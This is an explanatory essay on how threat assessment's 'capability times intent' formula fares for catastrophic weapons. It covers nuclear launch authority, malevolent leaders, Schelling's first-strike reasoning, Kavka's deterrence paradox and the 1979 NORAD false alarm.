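# How the availability of catastrophic destructive capability changes threat assessment

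## What is threat assessment, and what counts as a catastrophic capability?

Threat assessment means judging how much danger a person, group or state poses. Intelligence agencies do it for governments, armies do it before a campaign, and police forces do it when someone receives a death threat. Analysts in all these settings usually assess what the actor could do and what it wants to do. The method developed in response to enemies whose attacks, short of a world war, kill dozens or thousands of people. Since 1945 a few governments have acquired weapons that could kill hundreds of millions, and some researchers fear that advances in biotechnology will let small groups acquire comparable power. This method may not work for threats on that scale.

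### Capability times intent

The usual statement of the method is an equation. J. David Singer, an American political scientist, published it in 1958 in an article on Cold War disarmament:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

The pairing of capabilities and intentions predates Singer. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, traced it to an American military text of 1936 and found it again in British and American assessments from the late 1940s. Singer gave it a memorable form. His formula described how threatened one government feels by another, based on estimates that may be wrong. Most later users dropped the references to both perception and estimates. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, recalls that the version widely accepted among defence analysts was "threat = capability x intent".

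Capability has generally been the easier factor to assess. Abbot E. Smith, in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), defined it as whatever a foreign state or organisation can do that would affect American security. He thought that working out what a state can do was close to a science, which an agency could teach, while predicting what it will do was necessary but hazardous and partly a matter of luck. Smith also distinguished gross capability, which ignores possible interference by an opponent, from net capability, which allows for it. An estimate that China could send and supply about 150,000 troops in Indochina was gross, while an estimate that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbours was net.

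No document could list every capability of a large state, so the CIA's estimators left out those they judged improbable or unimportant. Excluding the improbable ones reintroduces a guess about intent before anyone reads the estimate. This exclusion suits ordinary dangers better than extreme ones, because a very unlikely action can still be the most important one to consider.

Intent is what the actor wants to do with its capability. Destructive intent means wanting mass destruction, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

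Singer's equation multiplies capability by intent, so "if either one is zero, the threat is zero", as the political scientist Richard Betts wrote in a passage Vandepeer quotes. A government can therefore try to reduce a threat by addressing either the weapons or the hostility. Singer wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat instead ended because the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent disappeared, although thousands of warheads remained.

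Analysts still calculate threat by multiplying will by capability. *An Era of Hybrid Collusion* (Miller, Sheagley and colleagues, 2026) scored sixteen armed groups and four states from 0 to 10 on their will to attack the American homeland and on their capability to do it. Graduate students wrote the report for a US Army command, and it does not represent the Army's views. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, got 7.3 for will and 6.7 for capability, for a total of 48.9 out of 100. North Korea scored highest, with 84. Multiplying gives odd results at the extremes. A state with 10 for capability and 1 for will would score 10, well below the 26.5 given to the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel, a force of two or three thousand fighters for whom attacking America is not a priority. Because capability is capped at 10, the scale also cannot reflect the difference between being able to kill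 thousands and being able to kill a billion.

Later writers added two factors. Opportunity is access to the target at a time when an attack could succeed, and vulnerability is any weakness in the target that would let an attack do damage. Vandepeer found that these supplement the original pair rather than replace it. Vulnerability received more attention after the attacks of September 2001, when analysts who could not identify the next attacker studied what he might hit instead. They found that the list of targets in an industrial country is almost endless. Police have a similar formula, "means, motive and opportunity", but detectives mostly use it to find a suspect for a crime that has already happened.

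### Why the rule works for ordinary violence

Suppose a man who has lost his job sends his former manager a threatening letter. The police officer will want to know whether he has a weapon, whether he can reach the manager and whether he means it. If he is in prison three hundred miles away, or if the letter turns out to be a teenager's prank, the officer can reasonably set the case aside.

If the officer is wrong, the result may be a murder, which is terrible, but the man's means limit the harm. Police forces also see many such letters, so over the years they can learn which signs tended to come before an attack and make better assessments.

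It is easy to underestimate how much a lack of means limits the harm attackers do. At Columbine High School in 1999, two students killed thirteen people. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), a paper on the kinds of people who might cause a global disaster, points out that their propane bombs failed to explode, and that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the bombs had worked. Torres thinks people with the same hatred and a much more powerful weapon would plausibly have used it.

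Even for ordinary violence, the rule misses harm done without hostility, because it multiplies by hostility. Miller and colleagues concede that Latin American criminal groups rank low in their scoring even though these groups cause the most aggregate damage to the United States. The groups treat the country as a market and have no political quarrel with it.

### What makes a capability catastrophic

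A catastrophic capability is the practical means to kill a large part of humanity or wreck civilisation, which includes being able to deliver a weapon as well as having one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which an average person could build a hydrogen bomb. He argues that a person acting alone would still struggle to devastate civilisation, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught. A pathogen that could kill billions after being released in one place would not require that effort.

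Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With more than eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is over 1.2 billion deaths. He set the threshold high enough that preventing such a disaster would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, such as much heavier surveillance. He thought a disaster well short of human extinction would be bad enough to do so.

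Bostrom's threshold is still high. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, cites estimates that a nuclear exchange between the superpowers at the time of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have killed more than 200 million people. That number was between six and seven per cent of the world's population of about 3.1 billion. It falls short of Bostrom's threshold for deaths, though the economic collapse might have been large enough to qualify. The toll could also have been higher because, as Bostrom notes, war planners of the period largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

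Human extinction is a much higher threshold than Bostrom's, which an event could pass while leaving 85 per cent of people alive. Torres also distinguishes extinction from a permanent collapse that people survive in a badly reduced state. Researchers disagree about whether nuclear war could cause extinction, even with a severe nuclear winter, but a large nuclear arsenal is a catastrophic capability either way.

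### Four routes to use

Singer's equation is about deliberate use, in which somebody with authority over the weapon understands the situation, wants mass destruction and orders it. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have chosen to use them.

In inadvertent use, the person in charge also decides to attack, but does so because of a false belief, for instance that enemy missiles are already in the air. In accidental use, nobody decides to attack. A fault sets off a weapon, for example, or a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. In unauthorised use, someone decides to attack without the authority to do so, as when an officer fires without orders.

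Military history gives some reason to take these possibilities seriously. The United States for a time kept nuclear bombers continuously airborne so that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, and Bostrom notes that this raised the risk of accidental or unauthorised attacks. Robert Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation during the Cuban crisis. He thinks this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. But even an analyst in Moscow who had correctly read the White House's intentions would not have predicted what the ships did.

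Only deliberate use requires the government being assessed to intend destruction. A president who dreads war can still launch on a false alarm, and an analyst who had correctly judged him peaceful would not have foreseen it. In unauthorised use, the officer may want destruction, but the government does not. If the government's intent is set to zero, the equation gives zero threat for every route, including the three that do not depend on its intent.

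Vandepeer reports that Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden, two researchers on decision-making, object that methods of this kind assume states act on purpose. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* describes a similar worry among some nuclear strategists, who consider rational nuclear conflict unlikely and therefore see accidental war as the gravest threat to peace. Torres argues that far more people seem to be in a position to cause an existential disaster by mistake than would ever do so on purpose.

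Intent still matters. Torres compares a world of gentle beings who own many species-destroying technologies with a world of warlike beings who own just one, and judges the second more likely to destroy itself. In the gentle world, though, most of the remaining danger is error, which looking for hostility would not reveal.

### Expected loss

A defender of the equation could broaden "intent" to mean the chance of use from any cause. The multiplication then works, but the second factor is a probability rather than an estimate of what anyone wants. The result is close to what risk analysts call expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Greenhough notes that the two formulas are similar but is unsure whether either inspired the other.

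Stigler recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban crisis "between one in three and even". If war had meant 200 million deaths, the expected loss was between 67 million and 100 million deaths. Even if Kennedy was too pessimistic and the chance was only one in a thousand, the expected loss would have been 200,000 deaths, more than sixty times the number who died in the attacks of September 2001. The calculation is the same whether the war would have begun by design or through a misunderstanding.

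Calculating expected loss requires a probability, and nobody has a good way to measure one for events of this kind. Expected loss is also the same for 200,000 certain deaths as for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200 million, although a society could recover from the first and might not recover from the second. But it does weight harm by its probability, whereas the "one percent doctrine" of American counter-terrorism after 2001 called for treating some small chances as certainties.

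The officer with the threatening letter could count on having other letters to learn from. A government that misjudges a catastrophic capability may not get a second case, because one event could destroy the institutions that would have learned from it, and extinction would leave nobody to learn. Bostrom notes that we can invent but "we cannot un-invent", so once people know how to make such a weapon, nobody can remove it from the world.

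The evidence that might have improved the first judgement is missing too, whereas a police force might have ten thousand letters on file to learn from. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no civilisation appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Someone else could take the nuclear record as a sign that deterrence works, and a record with no catastrophes in it gives little help in deciding between the two explanations.

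Assessing a catastrophic capability also requires estimating how many people, groups, states or machines have it, whereas the officer can assess one angry man without asking how many others there are. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no other kind of actor ever has. Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of them would not be so alarming, provided that circumstances gave ordinary leaders no strong reason to strike. If ten million people had the same power, about ten of them would use it at that rate. This calculation covers only deliberate use, and each new holder also adds to the chance of an accident, however peaceful that holder is.

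## Does destructive intent matter when only a few actors could destroy humanity?

Suppose one person in a million would choose mass destruction if they had the means. With more than eight billion people alive, that is about eight thousand people. Hardly any of them could act on the wish, because nine states own all the nuclear weapons. If those states picked their leaders at random from all of humanity, the chance that at least one leader wanted mass destruction would be about nine in a million.

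This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's remark about destructive capability held by only a handful of actors. Analysts who accept it can focus on accidents, false alarms and the pressures that might push an ordinary leader to strike first, rather than on whether any head of government hates humanity.

The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, and Bostrom does not claim to have measured it. At one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of nine leaders is of this kind would be about 0.9 per cent, and at one in a hundred it would be nearly 9 per cent. If each of the nine states changed its leader every five years, 180 people would have the weapons over a century. The chance of a destructive leader among them is only about one in 5,600 at a rate of one in a million, but about one in six at one in a thousand. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the rate among leaders is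 close to the rate among everyone else.

### How people come to lead nuclear states

People who become heads of government have usually wanted the job for a long time, beaten others who wanted it too, and had some luck. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that this contest often favours malevolent people, by which they mean people who have very high levels of at least some of the four traits that psychologists group as the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt, and sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

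People with these traits often crave power, and the traits may help them get it. In a revolution or a lawless state, someone who is reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a considerable disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann cite research on business, military and political leaders, and think malevolent people might be more common among such leaders than in the general population.

The cited historical evidence is mostly about dictators, above all Hitler, Stalin and Mao. All three had a direct part in some of the worst atrocities in history, and their biographers describe personal cruelty as well as political ruthlessness. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire, and their deaths were filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler loved the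 film and watched it repeatedly.

Althaus and Baumann recognise that cruel leaders and terrible events could be correlated without the leaders having caused the events. Political collapse and extremist ideology might explain both the atrocities and the rise of the people who ordered them. Althaus and Baumann even grant that ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. Their best reply is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm, so the leader seems to have made some difference. They also cite Gallagher and Allen, who found in 2014 that American presidents with higher altruism scores were less likely to use military force.

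Another objection is that power makes ordinary people malevolent after they take office. If so, screening candidates would achieve less than Althaus and Baumann hope. But the lottery argument would still fail, because leaders corrupted by power are no more like random members of the public than leaders who were always cruel.

Hindsight is harder to deal with, because historians may notice every sign of cruelty in a leader who killed millions and overlook the same signs in one who did some good. Stalin took no personality test before he came to power, and any judgment of a dead person's character is uncertain. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this problem, and they say there is "fairly weak" evidence that malevolent leaders worsen wider dangers, such as war between great powers.

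A malevolent actor may not want to destroy humanity. A tyrant usually wants people to rule over. Stalin had atomic bombs from 1949 until his death in 1953, and Mao had them from 1964 until his death in 1976, but neither used one in war. Their arsenals were small and their enemies could have hit back much harder, so this tells us little about what either man would have done without those constraints. But it does suggest that a ruler can be cruel to his own subjects and still be cautious about nuclear war.

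Competition for office may even make purely destructive motives rarer among leaders than in the general population. Bostrom lists delusion, nihilism and curiosity about what would happen among the reasons a person might set off a city-destroying bomb. People with motives like these would probably struggle to hold a party or an officer corps together for twenty years. Althaus and Baumann note that under a hereditary monarchy, or a real lottery for office, leaders would be just as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. A ruthless contest could raise that likelihood and a good selection procedure could lower it, and they think democracies plausibly choose more trustworthy leaders.

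Malevolent traits would probably matter most in a crisis. Althaus and Baumann cite findings that link psychopathy in particular with extreme risk-taking, and they expect malevolent people to make threats more readily and put less effort into peaceful bargaining. They give the example of a situation like the Cuban missile crisis, where such recklessness would be dangerous. A malevolent leader could bluff too often and start a nuclear war without wanting one.

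### Who can order a launch

Some of the nine nuclear-armed states may not have a catastrophic capability. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia had almost 86 per cent of them. The other seven states had roughly 1,700, including about 620 in China. The United States and Russia also had nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, and France and Britain had a few.

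In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which models how long civilisations survive, John Sotos estimates that about two people, the American and Russian leaders, are able to end ours. He considers the ability to deliver the weapons as well as possession of them. Whether a smaller arsenal could kill 15 per cent of humanity depends heavily on the targets and on how much the smoke would cool the climate. With two holders instead of nine, the lottery would give a chance of two in a million, which hardly changes the argument.

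Whether the holder is a state or a person matters more. In the United States the holder is one person, the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, as part of the constitutional role of commander in chief. The president may consult military advisers, but they must then pass on the order and carry it out. General John Hyten, when he commanded American nuclear forces, described his job as giving advice. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, cites an earlier edition of the primer as evidence that Congress does not have to agree either.

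To order a nuclear strike, the president proves his or her identity with a set of personal codes, often called the "biscuit", according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the communications network behind the codes consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in aircraft and in space. A 2020 Pentagon handbook, quoted by the Service, gives the network the tasks of letting the president authorise nuclear use in a crisis and preventing unauthorised or accidental use, neither of which includes checking whether the president's decision is sensible.

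Requiring a second official to approve any attack would make an unprovoked one much less likely. Suppose one leader in a hundred were reckless enough to order such an attack. If one official in a hundred were equally reckless, the chance that both were reckless would be one in ten thousand. That assumes their characters are unrelated, which is optimistic because leaders tend to choose their own deputies and may choose people like themselves. Requiring a second approval would also slow the response to a real attack, and might make a response impossible if the attack had killed the second official.

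Delegation has the opposite effect. If a president allowed ten commanders to launch on their own judgement, eleven people could start a nuclear war instead of one. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. The public learned the details only decades later, so an outsider counting the people who could launch today could easily miss some.

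Other governments generally publish less about their rules. The decision belongs to the prime minister in Britain and the president in France. A British prime minister also writes "letters of last resort", which submarine commanders are to open if an attack has destroyed the government. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the nuclear command system, and it is unclear to outsiders whether the president could act without the other two. India and Pakistan each officially leave the decision to a council under the prime minister. North Korea's nuclear law of 2022 gives command to Kim Jong Un alone and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. China says little about who would take part in the decision, and Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

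Machines could in principle hold destructive capability too. Kristensen and Korda report that nuclear states now use artificial intelligence in many of their command and communications systems. Analysts assume that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and that it has no part in launch authority. This is hard to confirm because all nine states keep these systems highly secret.

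In several of the nine nuclear-armed states, one person's judgement may determine whether the weapons are used. India and Pakistan formally give this decision to councils, which could restrain a reckless leader if their members were willing to object. The rules do not determine whether members would object, or whether officers in any of the nine states would obey an order that seemed insane to them.

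### Do weapons alone make a threat?

All this assumes that a holder's character is worth studying. Some scholars of international relations doubt that governments can know each other's intentions well enough to rely on them, and this doubt is a reason to look mainly at weapons.

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, is the best-known defender of this position. He belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power. He argues that no government can be completely certain what another intends, and that no higher authority exists to protect it if it guesses wrong. Weapons are easier to observe than intentions, and they last longer. Kristensen and Korda report that the United States will keep its Minuteman III missiles in service until at least 2050, after delays to their replacement. The country will hold six more presidential elections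 by then, so even a Russian analyst who understood the current president perfectly would know very little about the people who will command those missiles in the 2040s.

Stephen Walt, another realist, gave intentions more weight. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) he argued that states form alliances against threats, not simply against power. He judged how threatening a state was by its total resources, its distance, its offensive weapons and how aggressive its intentions appeared. This helped him explain why western European countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was richer than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was much closer, and western Europeans thought Moscow was more likely to attack.

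Alexander Wendt went further than Walt. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, he argued that weapons have no meaning for other states apart from what the states know and expect of each other. His example was that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend of the United States and North Korea is not. If threat is capability multiplied by intent, this holds as long as the estimate of North Korea's intent is more than a hundred times the estimate of Britain's, which few Americans would find hard to believe.

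Wendt agrees with Mearsheimer that governments can never be certain about each other's intentions, but he thinks less follows from it. He wrote that he could not be certain of walking to his class safely either, and that "possibility is not probability". Governments that expect the worst of each other arm themselves, which frightens their neighbours into arming too. Wendt argues that governments learn these expectations from past behaviour, and that different behaviour can change them, as Soviet efforts at reassurance did in the late 1980s.

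American policy towards Britain fits Wendt's account well. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many it has. These changes should have worried Washington if it judged threats by capability alone. Yet in 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda, Britain announced it would buy twelve nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft from the United States to join NATO's arrangement for sharing nuclear weapons.

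Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007), in *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, tested the realist explanation of threat perception against Wendt's constructivist one in three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. People felt more threatened when their side was militarily weak, as realists predict, and less threatened when they felt they shared an identity with the other side, as Wendt would predict. In two of the three experiments, how much military power affected the feeling of threat depended on shared identity. Shared identity also made people more willing to cooperate on economic policy.

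Neither explanation fully accounts for these results, which is roughly what Walt would have expected. In a book on the subject, Rousseau also presents a model of when ideas decide how threatening another state seems. However, these were laboratory experiments, and heads of government in a real crisis have more information and more at stake than the participants did. The experiments also could not have detected whether a feeling of threat or safety was mistaken, and people may be wrong to feel safe beside a well-armed friend.

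Hostility is a weaker guide to danger when capabilities are catastrophic. Wendt was asking what threatens the United States, and his example leads to a different conclusion if one asks who could kill a large part of humanity. Five nuclear weapons could destroy a few cities, however much their owner hated the people in them, but five hundred might kill far more people, many of them in countries that had no part in the war, if the smoke damaged harvests around the world. Britain's friendship with the United States makes a deliberate attack on American cities very unlikely, but it doesn't prevent a technical fault in a British submarine or reassure countries that are not Britain's friends.

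Mearsheimer is right that a large arsenal deserves attention whoever owns it, but, as Wendt argues, one cannot estimate the chance of a deliberate attack from the number of warheads. An assessor needs to know about both the arsenal and its owner. Where one person has sole authority to order an attack, the owner's intentions are largely that person's.

### The many and the few

The lottery argument is partly right about everyone else. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) reviews research on the people and institutions that could cause a global catastrophe. In one of the studies it covers, Kallenborn and Ackerman searched for groups with both the motive and the means to kill everyone and found none. In another, Sandberg and Nelson modeled a biological attack as a series of steps, from having the idea through testing it to spreading the agent worldwide without getting caught. Each step is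 harder for people with few resources. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that a small number of powerful actors account for more of the risk than a large number of weak ones, although this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

As long as only a few actors can destroy humanity, the number of people who want the world to end has very little effect on whether it ends. Suppose nine leaders have that capability, and 8,000 of the world's eight billion people want the world to end. If leaders were chosen at random, the chance that one of the nine was among those 8,000 would be about nine in a million. If counselling and policing halved the group to 4,000, the chance would fall to about four and a half in a million.

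Suppose one nuclear leader has no wish to destroy anything but is so rash that they have a one per cent chance of launching a large attack during a crisis. Better judgement, or a better adviser, might halve that chance to half a per cent. With these invented numbers, the reduction in risk is more than a thousand times as large as the reduction from halving the number of people who want mass destruction.

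This should make the assessor's job easier, since an assessor can study nine leaders individually but not eight billion people. Unfortunately, experienced politicians have often misjudged leaders they had every reason to study. Althaus and Baumann recall that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill noted this mistake but did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Truman also thought Stalin would keep his agreements. The most dangerous people have good reasons to hide what they are like, and those with enough self-control can do it for years.

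Governments already investigate the character of people with much less power. In the United States, when someone needs a top-secret clearance, investigators may interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read medical records and sometimes use a lie detector. Most elected offices require no personality test. Althaus and Baumann would like researchers to develop measures of malevolence, perhaps using brain imaging, that a clever candidate could not cheat. They admit that this would be difficult and expensive, that any test would sometimes be wrong, and that a government could use one to brand its political opponents as psychopaths.

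## How could a catastrophe happen if no one wants it?

Even if every leader of a nuclear state had passed a perfect test of character, two of them could still fight a war that neither wanted. One might attack because waiting seemed more dangerous, or because a warning system showed missiles that did not exist.

### The fear of being struck first

Thomas Schelling, an economist and leading theorist of nuclear strategy, compared two frightened nuclear powers to a householder and a burglar. The householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other may have the same fear, which is a further reason to shoot first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational people could end up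 shooting each other this way. He included the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

In a simplified version of his model, a government fears an attack. If it strikes first, it suffers a loss of *a*, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. If it waits and the enemy attacks, it suffers a larger loss, *b*. If it waits and the enemy does nothing, it loses nothing. If the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, the average loss from waiting is *p* × *b*, so striking first has the lower average loss when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

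Suppose a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, so that a country would lose 10 million people if it struck first and 100 million if it were struck first. A leader who wanted only to minimize expected deaths at home would attack if they thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 10 per cent, the ratio of the two losses. The enemy's leader, with similar weapons, would do the same. In a serious crisis, each could easily think the other was that likely to attack.

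If both countries put missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, striking first no longer prevents retaliation, so it might lead to 95 million deaths instead of 10 million. The ratio is now 0.95, and a leader would have to be 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. This is why second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, can calm a crisis. Making nuclear war deadlier would not have the same effect by itself. If larger warheads had doubled both of the original death tolls, the ratio would still have been 0.1, and the leader would have had no more reason to wait.

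This simple case leaves out deaths in the other country, and a leader who counted them would usually want to be surer before attacking. It also treats *p* as fixed, although the enemy's decision depends partly on what it expects this government to do.

Schelling dealt with that problem by giving each side a known chance of attacking even when it had no good reason to, whether through irrationality, misunderstanding or a mistake. In his example, peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack was worth 0.5, and being the victim of one was worth minus 0.5. With a 20 per cent chance of an unreasonable attack by each side, both still did better by waiting. If the chance rose above 50 per cent for either side, both would attack at once. As long as both sides knew the two chances, worrying about the other's fears did not give them a new reason to attack. Either one side already had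 enough reason without that worry, or neither did even with it.

Warning systems can produce the spiral that this first model lacked. A radar crew may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. If commanders demand less evidence before they respond, they will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. A country that feels in greater danger has good reason to accept more false alarms. But this makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which puts its enemy in greater danger and gives the enemy a reason to demand less evidence too.

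As a made-up example, suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake when it feels safe, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point it sees in the other side's chance of attacking. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If the rise is nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 20 per cent. If it is a full point, they never settle, and both sides keep lowering their standards of evidence until one of them attacks.

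Schelling drew some odd practical conclusions from this. A government may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles give their owner a reason to strike first, but weapons that can kill only civilians do not. Protecting bombers may do more for peace than trying to protect cities. By his reckoning, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. In a 1960 magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he asked for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

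Bostrom treats this as one example of a wider problem, which he calls a Type-2a vulnerability or "safe first strike". In such cases, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and their circumstances give them strong incentives to do so. He notes that American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces. Submarines did the most to make those forces secure. Missiles in hardened silos were less reassuring, because a country with enough of them for some to survive an attack might also have enough to disarm its enemy.

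Bostrom imagines a more dangerous Cold War, in which submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have escaped almost unharmed, or might have believed that it would. In the simple model, *a* would have been close to zero, and the slightest suspicion would have been a reason to attack, even if the leaders had been the same people as in the real Cold War.

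A country can have an incentive to risk catastrophe even if it doesn't want to attack anyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance, with ten more years of work needed to be sure. The Americans would presumably have liked everybody to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler might not. They could have gone ahead with a test that had a 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth.

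### Intentions that depend on an attack

A second-strike force deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks the government that owns it would use it. Deterrence therefore depends on conditional intent, which is a readiness to cause mass destruction only if a stated event occurs. Singer's equation includes one estimate of intent, but assessing such a government requires two, because its intention to attack may be close to zero today and close to certain an hour after its cities are destroyed.

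In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But the country knows that retaliating would be wrong if the attack came anyway, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the whole world's recovery and perhaps spread enough fallout to destroy the human race.

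People usually accept that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows to be wrong, and making the intention conditional does not seem to excuse it. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, he is nearly as bad as a murderer even if the neighbour stays polite. Yet by forming the intention to retaliate, the country would probably save millions of lives and harm nobody. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He thinks deterrent intentions are special because people adopt them to prevent the event that would call for the act. The man who resolves to kill his neighbour is different because he would like to kill him.

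This leads Kavka to a further paradox about whether a rational and moral leader could form the intention to retaliate at all. Such a leader, whom Kavka calls "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", would see conclusive reasons not to retaliate after an attack, and so could hardly intend beforehand to ignore them.

Other philosophers have tried to resolve the paradox. Anthony Kenny kept the ordinary principle about wrongful intentions and condemned nuclear deterrence. David Gauthier accepted that forming the intention could be right and argued that carrying it out would then be right too. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but rejects the one based on wrongful intentions. David Lewis, in *Devils Bargains*, agreed with most of Kavka's reasoning but stressed that many cases of deterrence involve no paradox, since forming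 the intention might be wrong because it was too risky or unlikely to work. Kavka himself expected real cases of the paradox to be rare, because a defender can usually bluff.

Assessors have to predict what a leader would do, even if they leave the moral question open, and the paradox makes that harder. By the time a leader had to choose, retaliation could no longer prevent the attack, so a humane leader might decide against it. But a leader who had always planned to hold back might order it in a rage. Very few people have faced a choice like this, and leaders may not know themselves what they would do. A British prime minister has to write down a decision in advance, in the letters of last resort, but foreign analysts cannot read them.

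*Deterrence and Perception* separates two judgements a government needs to make to deter an enemy: what the enemy would regard as a punishment, and whether the enemy expects the threat to be carried out. Governments have got both wrong. In 1906 Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the fighting there damaged American property. Both Cuban factions thought American troops would help them, so they began to harass Americans and their property. Jervis thinks misjudging whether a state will act on its threats is probably the more important cause of failure. When he wrote in the early 1980s, scholars knew remarkably little about how governments form such judgements, or even whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a regime or a country.

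Conditional intent also makes error more dangerous. If a leader is certain to retaliate when attacked, the chance of a mistaken launch is the chance that the leader wrongly believes an attack has begun. The leaders whose threats deter best may therefore also be the most likely to launch in response to a false alarm.

### False alarms

Modern warning systems are meant to stop most errors long before a leader hears of them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes three steps at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the American system. If a satellite or radar shows a possible launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second kind of sensor appears to confirm it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are still confident the attack is real, they call a Missile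 Attack Conference, where the president must decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. The president would have half an hour at most, and almost no time if the missiles came from a submarine near the coast.

From 1977 to 1983, NORAD each year held between 43 and 255 of the lowest-level conferences and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. As far as the public knows, the United States has never held a Missile Attack Conference.

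On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet attack, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Staff then checked with the radar sites, but neither radar nor satellites showed any missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. The organisation says it took six minutes to establish that there was no attack.

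The best-known story about that alarm may be wrong. Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, told it in his memoirs (quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States*, 2012). An aide, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to ring Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. But Odom's notes from the time, which became public in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

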